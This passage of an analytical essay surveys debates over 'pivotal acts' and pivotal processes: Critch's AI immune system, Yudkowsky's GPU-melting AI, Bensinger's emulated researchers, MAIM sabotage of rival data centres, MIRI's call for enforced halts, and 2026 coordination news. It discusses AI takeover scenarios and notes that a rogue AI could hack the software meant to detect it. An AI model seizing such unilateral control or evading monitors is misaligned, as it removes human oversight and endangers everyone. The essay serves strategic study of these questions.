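A company would also struggle to keep its preparations secret. One participant with experience of hardware projects estimated that thinking of a solution had been less than 1 percent of the work, and making it function had been the rest. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s. During that time employees would talk, competitors would try to hire them, and the nearest government might seize the project. The participant also cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged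 Iran's uranium centrifuges but destroyed only perhaps a tenth of them, even though its makers knew exactly which machines they were attacking. This objection depends on how much building and testing the AI would need. An AI that could do everything through a few protein orders, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, would avoid many of these delays.

### A pivot without a single actor

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a second post from 2022, Critch distinguishes a result from the way people reach it. He imagines an "AI immune system", with far better security across the whole internet and a network of pulse emitters that shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, designing the emitters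 or installing them on their own territory.

Critch considers the process safer because it can change the world piece by piece instead of all at once. He also thinks it is easier, since the participants don't constantly alarm everybody else, and no company has to hire people who think like villains. He doesn't predict that humanity will succeed, and he asks readers to assume only for the sake of argument that the immune system he describes would be enough.

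Yudkowsky did not accept the assumption. He asked Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters and monitor every computer. He also asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether its drones would kill politicians who opposed it, and why anyone should expect it to stay friendly to its citizens. He said that he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He had already called the emergency measures in Critch's first post obviously impossible in real life, and had suggested that Critch try the simpler task of getting gain-of-function research banned.

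Another participant in the discussion tried to state Yudkowsky's claim: nobody can currently name a strategy that is both sufficient and within the Overton window or, in a more extreme version, no practical strategy is both. Critch's example doesn't meet the challenge of naming one. A pulse emitter would probably need an explosive charge, so one participant compared the network to a missile system and asked what it would do about false alarms, or about a rogue AI in Russia or China. Another pointed out that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for that AI to hack.

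But Critch's case allows for some controversial measures. States use force, and people react very differently when police with a warrant break down a door than when a private company does. A distributed process could include coercion that many governments had agreed on, which would avoid most of the fear and racing that Critch describes. The process would still have to work on countries that refused to join, and Yudkowsky was right to ask how it would.

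Bensinger offered a less destructive act than melting GPUs. An AGI would help people build fast, accurate emulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of the best thinkers would watch AGI projects around the world. They could intervene against a project before it became dangerous, without destroying property everywhere. He wanted people to look for more such options, and to choose a process instead of an act if that proved most likely to succeed. He objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because humanity would then be unprepared if it needed one.

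He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but people suffered much more from having no tests. Similarly, a company that renounces a pivotal act is less likely to destroy the world itself, but someone else may destroy it instead. Bensinger expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without added delays, so he considers any unnecessary delay to them close to suicidal.

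This answers Critch only if the careful company's attempt would succeed, and it doesn't answer Christiano's objection. Thousands of emulated researchers with the power to stop any AI project on Earth would be gentler than a swarm of nanomachines, but the governments they policed would still have to trust whoever controlled the researchers.

### Sabotage between states

Governments might not wait to find out whether they could trust the developer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country seems about to gain superintelligence, rival states will disable the project before it is finished. Those rivals would face disaster whether the country kept control of the system or lost it. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured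 destruction.

The attackers would begin with spying and then move to secret sabotage, such as coercing insiders into tampering with training data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power and cooling, and as a last resort they could bomb it. The project would struggle to protect itself. Building a huge data centre underground might take three to five times as long as a normal one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

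The same argument applies to a company planning a pivotal act, and its safety standard could alarm other states further. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Yudkowsky would accept almost a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is near-certain death. If a government didn't share his forecast and learned that a company was about to run its AI at such odds, it would have a strong reason to intervene.

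Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would deter states. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend deterrence, answer several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Iskander Rehman of RAND, a research institute, and his colleagues argued that a state has little to gain by giving in, since it loses its AI programme whether it stops or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still slow a determined rival and force it to spend money on protection. That is a good defence of sabotage as prevention, but with it they largely concede that the threat alone may not deter.

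Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney raised a different doubt. They pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may ever gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country could turn a small lead into a large one once AI did all the research on its successors. They want states to treat this fully automated research as a red line. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that such research might produce a superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

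The dispute therefore depends partly on takeoff speed, since deterrence works best when progress is slow enough for spies to notice and a pivotal act works best when it is too fast for them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours mutual deterrence over racing, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Good security against theft, which nearly everybody recommends, could thus make war more likely.

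To succeed, a company would have to either keep governments ignorant of the most important technology in the world or survive their attempts to stop it, although none of this proves that governments would act in time. A government might also take over the project and use the AI itself, and Christiano's objection would then apply to that government.

### MIRI's turn to governments

Yudkowsky used to look to an AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, but he now looks to states. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, when he called for an international moratorium in 2023, he wanted the signatories to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The plan assumes people can recognise a dangerous stage of AI development and interrupt it before it leads to anything smarter than humans.

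MIRI also changed its priorities, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. In a communications strategy published that May, it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's governance team, then compared the political alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. One is a US national project that races to advanced AI and takes control of AI development everywhere. In another, AI stays as lightly regulated as it is today, and in a third, states restrain each other by sabotage. They prefer a fourth, in which governments first build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and later use them. The national project is close to a pivotal act carried out by a government, and MIRI's own staff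 now consider its risks unacceptable, including loss of control and war between great powers.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe technical measures that would make a joint halt possible. They want governments to build this ability in advance, so that a later decision to stop would not have to wait for a way to enforce it.

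Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call for a worldwide ban that covers research as well as training, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best 2024 chips unsupervised. A 2026 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would stop AI development but let people keep using today's safe AI applications.

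Yudkowsky and Soares would use the extra years for human enhancement. Their plan resembles Arbital's example of the fast uploaded researchers, since both give better minds enough time to solve alignment. Enhancement doesn't require anyone to build an AGI first, but it is slow. If it means genetically engineering children, as Bostrom's account suggests, the children will need about two decades to grow up, and the halt must hold throughout. Even then, these more intelligent people might disagree about alignment, as their predecessors did.

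A halt could count as a pivotal act in Arbital's sense if it came with a plan for using the extra years. By Critch's definitions, it would be a pivotal process, because many states would share the work. Critch recommended something like this in 2022, although MIRI's version is more explicit about using force than his. Yudkowsky still wants the same outcome, but he now wants states to bring it about.

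However, he has largely abandoned the pivotal act as a target for alignment research. If states stop AGI development, there is little reason to judge a research proposal by whether it would help an AI melt GPUs. A halt would also make competitive alignment much less urgent.

MIRI now also shares Christiano's preference for policy over a takeover, but for a different reason. Christiano thought governments were more capable of such a policy than Yudkowsky did, while MIRI turned to politics as the remaining option after it lost hope of solving alignment quickly enough. A treaty would still raise Christiano's worry about a new world order. The United States and China already have the military power it would rely on, and dividing control between them is safer than giving it all to a company. But they would need to monitor the world's computers for decades, and a bad government could use the monitoring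 system for other purposes. Barnett and Scher count authoritarian lock-in among the main dangers of AI.

### Coordination in 2026

In September 2026, AI companies were asking others to restrain them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

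On 12 September, two months after the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. This gives weak support to Critch, who expected companies to enlist outsiders instead of planning to shut each other down. It is weak because evaluators don't by themselves slow anything, and a company with a secret plan for a pivotal act would be unlikely to announce it.

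The White House accord of 29 September fits Yudkowsky's low expectations of politics better. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but according to NDTV Profit the accord has no legal force, so it wouldn't stop a company that wanted to go ahead. Still, a first agreement made before any catastrophe is poor evidence of what governments would do after one.

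Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. These two countries would have to lead MIRI's treaty, so the talks slightly favour Christiano's view that policy has a chance, though they set no limit on training. The talks also fit Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that rivals will discuss their red lines, and the absence of public sabotage is little evidence of what intelligence agencies are doing.

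On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the US government regards advanced AI as a matter of national security, as both Christiano and *Superintelligence Strategy* would predict. It doesn't show whether the government means to restrain its own companies or help them win.
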